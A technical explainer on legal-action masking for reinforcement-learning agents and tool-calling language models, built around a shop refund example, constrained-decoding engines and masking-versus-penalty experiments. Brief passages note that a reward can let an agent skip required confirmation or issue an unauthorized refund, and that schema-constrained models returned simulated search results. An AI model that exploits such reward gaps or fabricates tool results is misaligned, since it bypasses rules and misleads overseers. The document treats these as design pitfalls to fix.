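# Legal-action masking in the training of reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

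## What counts as a legal action, and how a policy chooses one

Legal-action masking stops a reinforcement-learning agent from choosing actions that the rules of its environment forbid. Much of the literature uses the name "invalid action masking". Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did, and an algorithm makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and in many environments most random actions fail, such as a purchase without the money for it or a call to software that doesn't exist. A mask is a list that marks each possible action as legal or illegal, and it gives each illegal action probability zero. The technique began with game-playing agents and now also applies to language models that operate software.

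For example, a shop might give a language-model customer-service agent three tools, which are functions the model calls by writing out a name and arguments. `search(query)` looks up orders and shop rules, `refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back, and `finish(answer)` sends the customer a final reply. One action is one complete call. A customer writes that one of the two $70 lamps in order 4417 arrived broken, so the order total is $140 and the sensible refund is $70. The agent can refund up to $100 on its own, but a supervisor has to approve anything above that.

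### Four levels of legality

An action is legal if the stated rules allow it in the current state. The model in the example writes its calls in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A call can break the rules at four levels.

| Level | Output | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `{"tool": "refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": 70` | The closing brace is missing, so a parser cannot read it. |
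| Schema | `{"tool": "refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": "seventy"}` | The amount must be a number. A call to `issue_refund`, which isn't one of the three tools, fails here too. |
| State | `{"tool": "refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": 700}` | The call is well formed, but the order total is $140. |
| Permission | `{"tool": "refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": 140}` | The order covers the amount, but no supervisor has approved it. |

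The levels differ in what a program must know to check them. To check syntax, it needs only the text. For a schema check, it needs the action schema, which is the formal description of the permitted tools with their fields, types and allowed values. To check state, it must read the order database, and to check permission, it must know who is acting and who has approved what.

Published taxonomies group errors differently. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, separates output that no program can parse from calls with wrong parameter names, wrong types or missing keys. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a single test for missing parameters, invalid types and unknown tools. The same test also fails a call when the tool reports an invocation error, which can depend on the state.

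A fixed schema can't check conditions that depend on the current state. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, requires each tool to have an input schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The schema for `refund` can require a positive number, but it can't check that number against what order 4417 cost unless someone rewrites the schema for every order. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schema can enforce the format of a date but can't ensure that the date is in the future.

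Permission is even harder to encode in a schema. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a demonstration in which any amount above 10,000 requires an approval code. The schema contains the code, so an invented string fails validation, but an agent that can read the code can copy it. The foundation notes that a production system would verify authorization on the server. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may also vary its list of tools with the caller's authorization. An agent without refund rights would then never see `refund`, but hiding tools does not enforce a $100 limit within a tool that the agent may use.

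The public example most similar to the lamp example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark where agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. *MUA-RL* (2025), a method for training tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, uses it for evaluation. The software enforces some restrictions. For example, it returns an error if a payment ID isn't in the customer's profile. Other restrictions exist only in a written policy. An airline agent must work out the baggage allowance from the policy and enter the number of paid bags, but the software doesn't check that number. The retail policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, requires the agent to refuse requests about other customers and to get an explicit yes before it changes an order. The reward depends only on the final database and on whether the replies contain the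 required information, so Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue a return without asking for confirmation and still get the full reward.

A common argument for masks is that an invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, where they count an action as valid when its preconditions hold and it has no catastrophic outcome. The argument is plausible for broken JSON or a refund of $700, where nothing useful happens. But an unauthorized refund of $140 can go through, please the customer and earn a high reward, so for permission rules it works only if the reward accounts for the rule.

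A legal action can still be a bad one, such as a refund of $7 for the broken lamp. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists the seven error types of the ToolScan benchmark. Two of them, too few calls and needlessly repeated calls, can consist entirely of legal actions. In those cases a legality mask doesn't prevent the error, and training has to correct it.

### From scores to a choice

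The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible choice a probability in the current state. A neural network produces a raw score for each choice, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The agent then samples, drawing one choice at random with those probabilities.

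*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a minimal example of masking. Four actions each have a logit of 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. In the shop, these could be a search, a $70 refund, a $700 refund and a final reply, with the $700 refund illegal. The mask replaces the illegal action's logit with a huge negative number (−100,000,000 in the paper's example) before the softmax, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

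The legal mass, written *Z*, is the total probability that the unmasked policy puts on legal actions. Here it is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The masked policy divides each legal action's probability by *Z*, so each becomes 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. This does not change the proportions among the legal actions.

*Z* also measures how much the mask changes the policy. Suppose another policy gives the $700 refund a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three actions 0.01. Its legal mass is 0.03, but with the mask it too chooses each of the three legal actions with probability 0.33, so the two agents behave identically until someone removes the mask. Low legal mass is normal at the start of training in large environments. In one of the game maps that Huang and Ontañón use, the agent must pick a unit from 576 squares, and usually only two of them hold a unit it can select. A uniformly random policy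 has a legal mass of about 0.003 on that choice alone.

### Learning from reward

A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. After it, the training algorithm asks whether each action did better or worse than expected, and the answer is the advantage: the reward that followed, minus a baseline such as the average. If rollouts on the lamp complaint earn 0.5 on average and this one earned 1, the advantage is +0.5. The policy gradient then converts advantages into a change of the network's parameters:

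$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward, *θ* is the set of parameters, *A* is the advantage, and *π(a | s)* is the probability of action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. For each action the agent took, the gradient of the logarithm is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

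Suppose the agent draws the search with the four equal logits and no mask, and the advantage is +1. Before scaling by the learning rate, the formula raises the search's logit by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three by 0.25. The logit of the correct $70 refund therefore falls, although the agent never tried it. Under a correctly implemented mask, the illegal action's logit receives no gradient.

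Four training methods and terms come up constantly in work on masks:

- **PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) takes several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts and, at each step, compares an action's new probability with the one it had when the agent sampled it. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the action gives no incentive to go further. Huang and Ontañón set the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.
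- **GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several rollouts of the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no second network to predict rewards. In the usual version it also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and every token of a rollout gets the same advantage.
- The **KL penalty** keeps fine-tuning from drifting too far. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trainer charges the policy in proportion to its divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it was before this stage of training.
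- **DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) works from pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked one as better. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with both measured against the reference model. In its basic form it needs no separate reward model and samples nothing during training, though a mask that changes those probabilities would change the comparison too.

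### When an action is a string of tokens

A game agent may pick its move in one draw. A language model writes a call such as `refund("4417", 70)` as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), drawing each one from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. The probability of the call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals and colleagues express the probability of an action the same way for a strategy game in which an action consists of a function and its arguments, although their first agents chose these parts independently for simplicity.

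Legality can therefore apply to each token or to the complete call. Suppose that the model writes whole-dollar amounts one digit at a time. After `70`, any further digit would make the amount at least 700, so a mask with access to the order total can forbid another digit. A check on the complete call runs after the model has finished writing, tests the call against the database, and accepts or rejects all of it. This check is far easier to build because ordinary validation code is enough, but a rejection comes late and doesn't by itself identify the token where the error occurred.

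Small per-token risks also add up. If an unmasked model puts 0.99 of its probability on legal tokens at every step, it writes a fully legal 20-token call with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

Commercial systems already apply masks token by token, a practice called constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes restricting the model's token sampling to output that fits the tool's schema, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that responses will not omit a required key or invent a value outside the allowed set. Both guarantees concern syntax and schema, so the $700 call still passes under the ordinary schema for `refund`.

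### What to do about an illegal action

One way to handle illegal actions is to mask the sampler so that the agent can't choose them. Another is an invalid-action penalty, where the agent can attempt an illegal action but the environment rejects it and lowers the reward. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties between 0 and −1 per illegal action. A penalty doesn't require a list of legal actions in advance, only a way to recognise an illegal action after the agent attempts it.

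A designer can also tell the agent which actions are legal without preventing it from choosing others. The environment in *StarCraft II* includes a list of available actions in every observation. Similarly, the shop agent's prompt could state that order 4417 allows refunds of up to $100 without approval.

With retrying, the tool rejects the $700 refund with an error message that gives the reason, and the model writes a new call. The Model Context Protocol recommends this approach for failed input validation and violations of business rules, and recommends that client software pass such errors back to the model. Before constrained decoding was widely available, developers also used retries to fix broken formatting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

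The last option, a loss mask, acts after sampling. It leaves selected tokens, or a whole rollout, out of the training loss, so the illegal call still happens but the algorithm learns nothing from it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used a related method to train OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network produced a value for every action parameter at every step, and they left the parameters that the chosen action didn't use out of the update because their gradients "would be pure noise".

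These methods can be combined freely. For example, a shop could mask for syntax and schema, return an error for an excessive amount, and exclude from the loss any rollout in which the database crashed.

### Masks in early game agents

Masks were an implementation detail of large game agents before anyone studied them closely. *StarCraft II* defined about 300 functions with 13 types of argument, and described in a few sentences how its agents mask unavailable functions and renormalise the remaining probabilities. The Dota 2 agent's full action space had 1,837,080 combinations (30 primary actions × 4 delays × 189 target units × 81 map offsets). Berner and colleagues wrote simple filters by hand to check, for example, whether a spell was ready or a valid target was nearby, and an average of 8.1 primary actions remained available in the games against the world champions. In *Action Space Shaping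 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki compared masked and unmasked agents and found the mask crucial for learning one of the StarCraft II mini-games. The same year, Huang and Ontañón criticised earlier work for treating masking as an "auxiliary detail", justified it theoretically, and tested how well it copes as the number of illegal actions grows. Many of these masks were partial. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) points out that the StarCraft II interface masked the type of action but not its parameters, and suggests this is one reason masking seemed to matter less there. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, still masks by action type, allowing the agent to attack only when enemies are present.

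## Building the mask

A mask needs a set of choices and a program that marks each one legal or illegal in the current state. The program is ordinary code when the choices are few enough to list. Game actions with many parts and tool calls that a language model writes token by token are too numerous to list.

### Finite actions

With a fixed list of actions, the network needs one logit per entry, and the mask has the same length.

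When an action has several parts, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to list. In microRTS, a small real-time strategy game used as a research test environment, an action has eight parts: a unit to command, an action type, four directions (for moving, harvesting, returning resources and building), a thing to build and a target to attack. On a map of *h* by *w* squares, the unit and the target can each be on any of *hw* squares, and the other six parts have 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 9216 combinations, so Huang and Ontañón count 9216(*hw*)² combined actions. That is about 3.06 billion on a 24 × 24 map. Their agent instead draws the eight parts separately, from 1,188 logits in total. As with the tokens of a call, the probabilities of the parts multiply, so the logarithm in the policy gradient is a sum of eight terms.

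When an action is split into parts, each part needs its own mask. Huang and Ontañón masked only the unit and the attack target, for simplicity, so their masked agent could still choose a parameter that didn't fit the action type.

Separate masks also can't express a rule that links two parts of an action. Suppose the lamp customer has a second order, 4309, for a $20 cushion, and the shop agent draws the order and the amount independently. A refund of $70 is legal for the lamp and illegal for the cushion. If the amount mask allows $70, the agent can overpay for the cushion, and if it forbids $70, the agent can't refund the lamp. The solution is for the agent to pick the order first, the program to build the amount mask for that order, and the agent to then pick the amount. The probability of the pair is π(order | *s*) × π(amount | *s*, order). The network should also receive the chosen order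 as an input, because otherwise it ranks the amounts the same way for both orders.

Drawing in sequence means that an early choice can lead to a dead end. If the shop has already refunded the cushion in full, choosing order 4309 leaves no legal amount, and softmax has nothing to distribute probability over. The first mask must allow only orders that still have at least one legal amount. Likewise, a mask for text must allow only tokens that can still lead to a legal output.

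### Calls written in tokens

For a language model, the masking software (usually called an engine) checks whether the text so far, plus one more token, can still grow into a legal call. Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, a company preprint about an engine for database queries, defines the mask in a form that simplifies to:

$$M(w)=\{t\in V : w\cdot t\in \mathrm{Prefix}(L)\}\ \cup\ \{\text{end, if } w\in L\}$$

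Here *w* is the text so far, *V* is the vocabulary, *L* is the set of complete legal outputs, and Prefix(*L*) is the set of all their beginnings. The end-of-output token is legal only once the text is complete. A mask that allowed only tokens that complete a legal output would normally be empty at the first step, because no single token is a whole call.

The engine compiles the action schema into a program that recognises legal text, because a table of every legal sequence would be too large to store. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens gives about 35 trillion sequences of length three. A flat schema like the one for `refund` needs only a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which character leads from one state to the next. General JSON allows objects inside objects to any depth, and a finite automaton can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets, so general engines use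 a parser that can. Either way, the engine keeps its current state and updates it after each token, without rereading the text.

The table below traces the $70 refund. It assumes JSON without spaces, a fixed field order, and one plausible way for a tokenizer to split the text.

| Text so far | Next token | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` | Only tokens that can open the object pass. `Sure` gets probability zero. |
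| `{"` | `tool` | The first key must be `tool`. |
| `{"tool` | `":"` | The token ends the key, adds the colon and opens a string. |
| `{"tool":"` | `ref` | Beginnings of `search`, `refund` and `finish` pass. `issue` fails. |
| `…"ref` | `und` | Only tokens that continue `refund` pass. |
| `…"refund` | `","` | The name is complete and more fields must follow. |
| `…"refund","` | `order_id` | The choice of `refund` fixes this key. After `search` it would be `query`. |
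| `…"order_id` | `":"` | The order number is a string, so a token that opens a string passes. |
| `…"order_id":"` | `4417` | Any text passes, including an order number that doesn't exist. |
| `…4417` | `","` | The amount is still missing, so another key must follow. |
| `…4417","` | `amount` | Only this key remains. |
| `…"amount` | `":` | The amount is a number. `":"` fails here because it would open a string. |
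| `…"amount":` | `70` | Digits pass. A quotation mark fails. |
| `…70` | `}` | The brace passes, and so would another digit. |
| the complete call | end | The end token passes for the first time. |

Tokenizers build their vocabulary from frequent strings of characters, without regard to grammar. The token `","` therefore spans three grammar symbols, ending one string, adding a comma and starting the next string. It's legal after the order number, because the amount must follow, but illegal after the query text in a `search` call, because the query is the last field and only the closing brace can come next. Both positions are inside a string value, so a single mask stored for "inside a string" would be wrong in one of them.

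Arjmandi proves in general that an engine can't safely cache a verdict for a token that crosses such a boundary if the cache ignores the rest of the parser's state. XGrammar, a widely used engine, introduced the usual remedy, which is to sort the vocabulary at each grammar position into tokens that always pass, tokens that always fail, and tokens that the engine must check at every step. The third group can be large. On an SQL grammar, Arjmandi's engine had to make about 25,000 such checks per step, until grouping tokens that must share a verdict reduced the number to about 150.

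Testing every token separately is slow. For an engine built on a general-purpose parser, *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) gives a worst-case running time per step that grows with the size of the vocabulary times the cube of the text's length. Arjmandi's engine stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. If no legal continuation begins with `b`, the engine discards the `b` branch at once.

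A mask doesn't stop the model from running out of tokens in the middle of a call. Arjmandi's engine reserves enough of the token budget for the shortest legal ending and writes that ending when the budget runs low. In a test with a half-billion-parameter model, 706 of 1,000 outputs ended this way. The method works only when the engine controls the generation loop, because a plug-in that only edits logits can't add tokens.

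### Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance

An engine compiles each schema once and computes a mask for each token. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that the engine can compile the schema while the model processes the prompt, and can compute each mask while the model computes the logits. This work delays the output only when it takes longer than the model step running in parallel.

Outlines and llguidance, two of the best-known engines, build masks at different times. Outlines builds an automaton and computes the masks for all its states in advance, according to IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*, while llguidance builds each mask when the model needs it. Outlines 1.3.1 passes full grammars to another engine, llguidance by default. Guidance AI, which develops llguidance, reports that the engine takes about 50 microseconds per mask on average and 2 milliseconds to start. It also reports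 that OpenAI had switched its Structured Outputs feature to llguidance by May 2025.

XGrammar prepares most of each mask in advance, but its original version had to compile the whole grammar before the first token. This delays agents, because their tools change from task to task. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compiles parts of the grammar on demand and reuses parts that occur in several schemas. In a simulation of 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, no request could reuse a complete grammar from an earlier one, but 79.9% of the smaller parts were reusable. On a dataset of tool-using conversations, compilation took about 10 ms, compared with more than 1,000 ms for the original version. XGrammar-2 also lets the model write free text until it produces a tag that opens a tool call, then enforces that tool's schema, and afterwards allows free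 text again.

Arjmandi timed the engines on an SQL grammar, with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, and on 315 JSON schemas. Only the slowest 1% of masks take longer than the 99th-percentile time.

| Engine | SQL: median | SQL: 99th percentile | JSON: median | JSON: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 589 µs | 31.8 ms | 10 µs | 2.7 ms |
| llguidance | 15 µs | 1.2 ms | 10 µs | 0.18 ms |
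| Outlines (through llguidance) | 62 µs | 0.56 ms | not tested | not tested |
| GRID | 6.7 µs | 15.9 ms | 28 µs | 7.7 ms |

The two tests ran on different machines, and GRID is Arjmandi's own engine, so the ranking may not be fully reliable. Results also change with the version and the grammar. Li and colleagues measured more than 1,000 µs per token for llguidance 1.2.0 on one tool-calling format, whereas Arjmandi used version 1.7.6 for the SQL test. A typical mask for ordinary JSON takes microseconds, but the slow outliers matter more because a server usually generates many outputs in one batch, and one late mask can delay the others.

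Measurements of whole systems give a better idea of how much masking slows generation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve throughput at batch sizes of 8 and above. But at batch size 8, throughput fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second (21%) for Qwen3-8B and from 1,121 to 1,063 (5%) for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues report a gap of at most 6% between XGrammar-2 and unconstrained generation, and Arjmandi reports 1.5% more time per token at batch size 32. Bad integration can slow generation far more than the masks themselves do. Arjmandi's first run at batch size 32 took about 50 times as long per token as unconstrained generation because of three faults in the serving code.

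### Choosing from a short list of strings

If the legal actions fit in a short list, the model can score each complete string and the program can draw from the list. Carta and colleagues (2023) trained a language model this way in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, in a text version of a grid world with actions such as "turn left". Their method, GLAM, adds up the log-probabilities of a string's tokens and applies softmax over the list:

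$$\ell(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\log p(a_i\mid s,a_{<i}),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(b)}}$$

Here *nₐ* is the number of tokens in string *a*. Illegal actions aren't on the list, so this method needs no token mask. The legal strings also keep the proportions the model gave them, which masking token by token can distort. Each string should include its closing bracket. Otherwise a refund of `7` can never score lower than a refund of `70`, because the probability of `7` includes the probability of every string that starts with `7`.

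Raw scores favour short strings because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose `finish("Sorry")` has three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and `refund("4417", 70)` has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Each token of the refund is more probable, but the whole string is less probable, because 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. After renormalisation, `finish` has a probability of 0.59 and `refund` has 0.41.

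Length normalisation divides each log-score by the number of tokens before the softmax. The exponentiated scores are then the geometric mean probabilities per token, 0.8 and 0.9, and the refund leads by 0.53 to 0.47. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan et al., 2024) uses this normalisation in its TWOSOME method, and also divides by the number of words instead of tokens. When a tokenizer splits a word, the later pieces are often nearly certain, so they raise a per-token average but add little information about the action.

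Normalisation creates its own problem by weakening the effect of the one token that distinguishes two actions. For example, suppose two ten-token refunds differ only in the order number. The right one has a probability of 0.99 on every token, and the wrong one has 0.99 on nine tokens and 0.01 on the order number. Raw scores give the right refund 99% of the probability. Length-normalised scores give it only 61%, even though the two strings are equally long and there was no length bias to correct.

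The other limit is the size of the list. The agent can choose from 100 possible refunds for order 4417 without approval if amounts are in whole dollars, and from 10,000 if they are in cents. The model must score all of them at each decision. Free-text arguments, such as the answer in `finish`, can't be listed unless the designer writes a few fixed replies.

### Live order numbers and refund limits

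The traced refund call accepted any order number and an amount with any number of digits, because a syntax engine doesn't look up orders in the shop's database. Someone has to write code to do that. For the order number, the code can replace "any string" in the schema with a list of the customer's current orders. For the amount, it needs a small automaton for the numbers 1 to 100, which permits another zero after `10` but not after `70`.

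JSON Schema has a keyword for a maximum value, but an engine may ignore it. According to *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software, a schema with numeric bounds can pass the initial check without any guarantee that the engine will enforce the bounds. Arjmandi's engine deliberately ignores some value limits, a convention Arjmandi attributes to XGrammar's defaults. A shop that writes "maximum 100" in its schema should therefore test whether the engine blocks a $700 refund before relying on the limit.

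Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, built a system that fills such slots with valid names from the current environment as the model writes. These names can be a database's columns or the variables the generated program has declared so far. When the column slot in their SQL test accepted any identifier, all 90 generated queries named a column that didn't exist. With valid names in the slots, the system can't produce such references, and the share of queries that returned the expected results rose from 76% to 100%. Throughput was 10.6% to 17.8% lower than with XGrammar alone. The model must still choose the right column among those that exist.

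The order of fields affects what a mask can enforce. If the model writes the amount before the order number, the mask can't apply a per-order limit to the amount, so the schema should put `order_id` first. SQL requires a query to list its columns before its tables, and Arjmandi proves that a left-to-right grammar mask therefore can't enforce column permissions that differ by table. Instead, a program checks the finished query and lets the model retry once with the violations listed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of executable queries from 91.3% to 94.5%.

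Live data also makes caching risky. Arjmandi's engine once reused cached masks across databases, and a randomised test showed that words from one database's schema had entered the mask for another. The same bug in the shop could put one customer's order number into another customer's mask. A syntax check would not catch this because the number is well formed. An order can also change between building the mask and issuing the refund, so the refund tool still has to check the call itself. When no program can compute legality from rules, a trained model can predict it, but its mask will contain prediction errors.

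### Masks that are too loose or too tight

A mask can mistakenly allow an illegal action or block a legal one. Allowing an illegal action often leaves evidence, such as an error message from the tool. Blocking a legal action is much harder to notice because the call never happens, and further training can't fix it because a masked logit gets no gradient.

To test whether a mask is too loose, a developer can generate calls by choosing at random among the permitted tokens and run each result through a separate validator. Arjmandi generated 10,000 outputs without a model in such a test, and all of them parsed. Random calls will rarely hit a specific forbidden name, so permissions need a targeted test too. Another of Arjmandi's programs tried to spell forbidden names wherever the grammar accepted a name. All 58 attempts failed, while nine permitted names went through, so the mask was not simply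 blocking everything.

To test for tightness, a developer can replay calls known to be legal and confirm that the mask permits each token. The test should also split the same text into tokens in different ways, because the single token `{"` produces the same text as `{` followed by `"`. On the 315 JSON schemas, Arjmandi counted 27 cases where XGrammar rejected valid data and 37 where it accepted invalid data. The counts for llguidance were 3 and 0. GRID's were 0 and 68, which shows that an engine can avoid rejecting valid data and still accept invalid data.

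Checking only whether finished outputs are valid doesn't test a mask's tightness. If the mask blocks the model's preferred token, the model takes another permitted path and still produces valid JSON, perhaps with a worse answer. Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* therefore compares the masks themselves. Across 5,047 schemas, it found millions of errors in XGrammar and llguidance and none that it could prove in dotjson, an engine from Picard's own company. The method is useful even to a reader who doubts the ranking.

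A tight mask can also leave the model with no legal token. One database in Arjmandi's tests had a column named `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the grammar didn't allow brackets in column names. The model could start the name because it was in the list of columns, but generation stopped at the bracket. The engine now checks every listed name against the grammar before it starts.

Sometimes there is no mask. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested 9,558 real-world JSON schemas and found that popular engines covered as few as 50% of them. Validating finished outputs and feeding the errors back to the model raised coverage to 95% and usually added one to three seconds per schema. A mask can also be missing without causing an error. NVIDIA warns that some combinations of schema and parser leave tool calls unconstrained, and that one of its supported backends ignores tool-call constraints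 by default. A training run should therefore record whether the mask was active for each rollout.

### How a JSON mask removed the tools

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a much more damaging case of tightness in a company's agent for trade inquiries. The agent had to look up a buyer with its tools and then return an analysis in a fixed JSON schema. The researchers tested models with the tools alone, with the schema alone and with both. With the tools alone, every model called a tool in every run. With both, none of the six open-weight models called a tool in any run, while GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the comparison, still did so in every run.

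The paper traces the cause in SGLang, a program for serving language models, using the Qwen models' tool-call format. SGLang applied the schema's mask from the start of the response. A Qwen tool call opens with a tag that begins with `<`, but the schema requires a JSON object, which begins with `{`, so the mask gave the tag probability zero. The paper lists `<` as illegal at every position, which is too strong because JSON allows it inside a string, although a tag there would only be part of the answer's text.

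Neither stronger instructions nor an API setting that requires a tool call helped. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also left the tool-call rate at zero, because training changes the logits and the mask then overwrites them. The answers still followed the schema, so a check of the JSON alone would have passed them all. But some contained empty lists, one described its contents as simulated search results, and others had a field stating that a search was necessary.

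The main experiment was small, with five runs per condition and a single prompt for the comparison across models. The small sample matters less for the Qwen format, because a token with zero probability can't appear in any number of runs. More than 200 further queries to one Qwen model also produced no tool calls. The same cause is plausible for the other open-weight models, but the researchers traced the mask only for Qwen's format. They also suggest that models may prioritize following the schema over calling tools, but the mask is enough to explain the missing calls in Qwen's format.

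Their fix uses two passes. The model first calls tools without the schema, then writes the final answer with the schema and without tools. In their production system this brought tool use back to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every answer still followed the schema. The second pass adds a round of generation and needs a longer prompt. Another fix is a single grammar that permits either a tool call or a final answer. NVIDIA's software has a setting for this, which is off by default. The shop agent avoids the conflict by treating the final reply as a tool call too, so `search`, `refund` and `finish` are alternatives in the same schema.

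### Why a schema needs an exit

A mask distributes all the probability among the permitted choices, even when the unmasked model gives them very little. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on an order from another shop, but the schema makes the agent pick one of the customer's two orders here. Without the mask, the model gives 0.96 to "none of these", 0.03 to order 4417 and 0.01 to order 4309. The mask removes "none of these", which leaves a legal mass of 0.04, and rescales the two orders' probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The agent then usually refunds order 4417, and the call passes every syntax and schema check.

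The schema should therefore include a value such as `"none"` or an action such as `finish("I can't do that")`, and the mask must keep it legal at the point where the model needs it. If the model can decline only when choosing a tool, it can no longer decline once it has written `refund` and has to supply an order number. If the customer has no orders, the list of order numbers is empty, and the mask must remove `refund` itself to avoid a dead end.

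The prompt should describe the same options as the mask. NVIDIA's software can forbid tool calls for one turn by banning the opening tag while leaving the tool descriptions in the prompt. The company warns that this can produce awkward phrasing and fragments that look like tool calls. Recording the legal mass during training helps find such conflicts, because a value that stays low in one kind of state suggests that the model keeps giving high probability to something the mask forbids. The cause may be a model error or a missing exit, and reading a few unmasked outputs usually shows which.

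The reward function also has to score refusals. If it scores refusing as highly as solving the problem, training won't favor issuing the $70 refund over refusing.

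## Masking compared with penalising illegal actions

In principle, a penalty can lead to the same policy as a mask, because the best policy's probability of taking illegal actions falls to zero as the penalty grows without limit. *VAM* (2026), which trains a language model on chess, treats a finite penalty as a soft constraint. Unlike a masked agent, a penalised agent has to attempt illegal actions to learn that they are illegal. Those attempts use up training time and can change the policy in states where the same action is legal.

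### A harvesting task on four map sizes

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in microRTS. A worker earned +1 each time it harvested resources and +1 each time it delivered them to its base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. They trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps, on square maps with sides of 4, 10, 16 and 24, using four random seeds per setting. The masked agent could select only valid units and targets. The other agents could select any square, and each illegal action added 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 to their reward.

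The table gives the average return over the last ten games.

| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Huang and Ontañón counted the task as solved when the average return passed 40. Masked agents reached that point after 9% of training on the smallest map (4 × 4) and 18% on the largest. Agents trained with the best penalty, −0.01, solved the 4 × 4 map after 14% of training, but no penalty produced a return above 1.00 on the larger maps.

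The masked agents found their first reward after 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps, whatever the size of the map. The unmasked agents needed between 0.40% and 3.43%. (The paper's text gives the 3.43% figure for a penalty of −0.01 on the 10 × 10 map, but its results table lists 1.57% for that penalty and 3.43% for a penalty of −1.) This delay doesn't fully explain the failures, because on the 16 × 16 map the unmasked agents found their first reward after about 2,000 steps, sooner than on the 4 × 4 map, and still finished with a return of 1 or less. They couldn't repeat the success often enough to learn from it.

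A rough calculation shows why map size matters. Suppose the worker stands next to one resource and an untrained agent chooses at random. To harvest the resource, the agent has to pick the worker's square, then `harvest` from six action types, then the right one of four directions. On the 24 × 24 map the probability is 1/576 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 1 in 13,800 per step, compared with 1 in 384 on the 4 × 4 map. With the mask, the agent usually has only two units to choose from, so the probability is 1 in 48 on every map.

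### Why a penalty of −1 earned nothing

The harshest penalty, −1, gave the worst returns. On the three smaller maps, agents trained with it learned to avoid invalid units, selecting none in their last ten games, but they harvested almost nothing. On the 24 × 24 map, they still picked a square without a valid unit about 50 times per game.

An agent can avoid every penalty by selecting its base and doing nothing, for a reward of zero. Early in training, a harvest attempt in the example above goes in a random direction and succeeds one time in four. If the other three directions each bring a penalty of −1, the average reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. The updates then make `harvest` less likely before the agent has learned which direction to choose. With a penalty of −0.01, the average is about +0.24, so trying to harvest is better than doing nothing.

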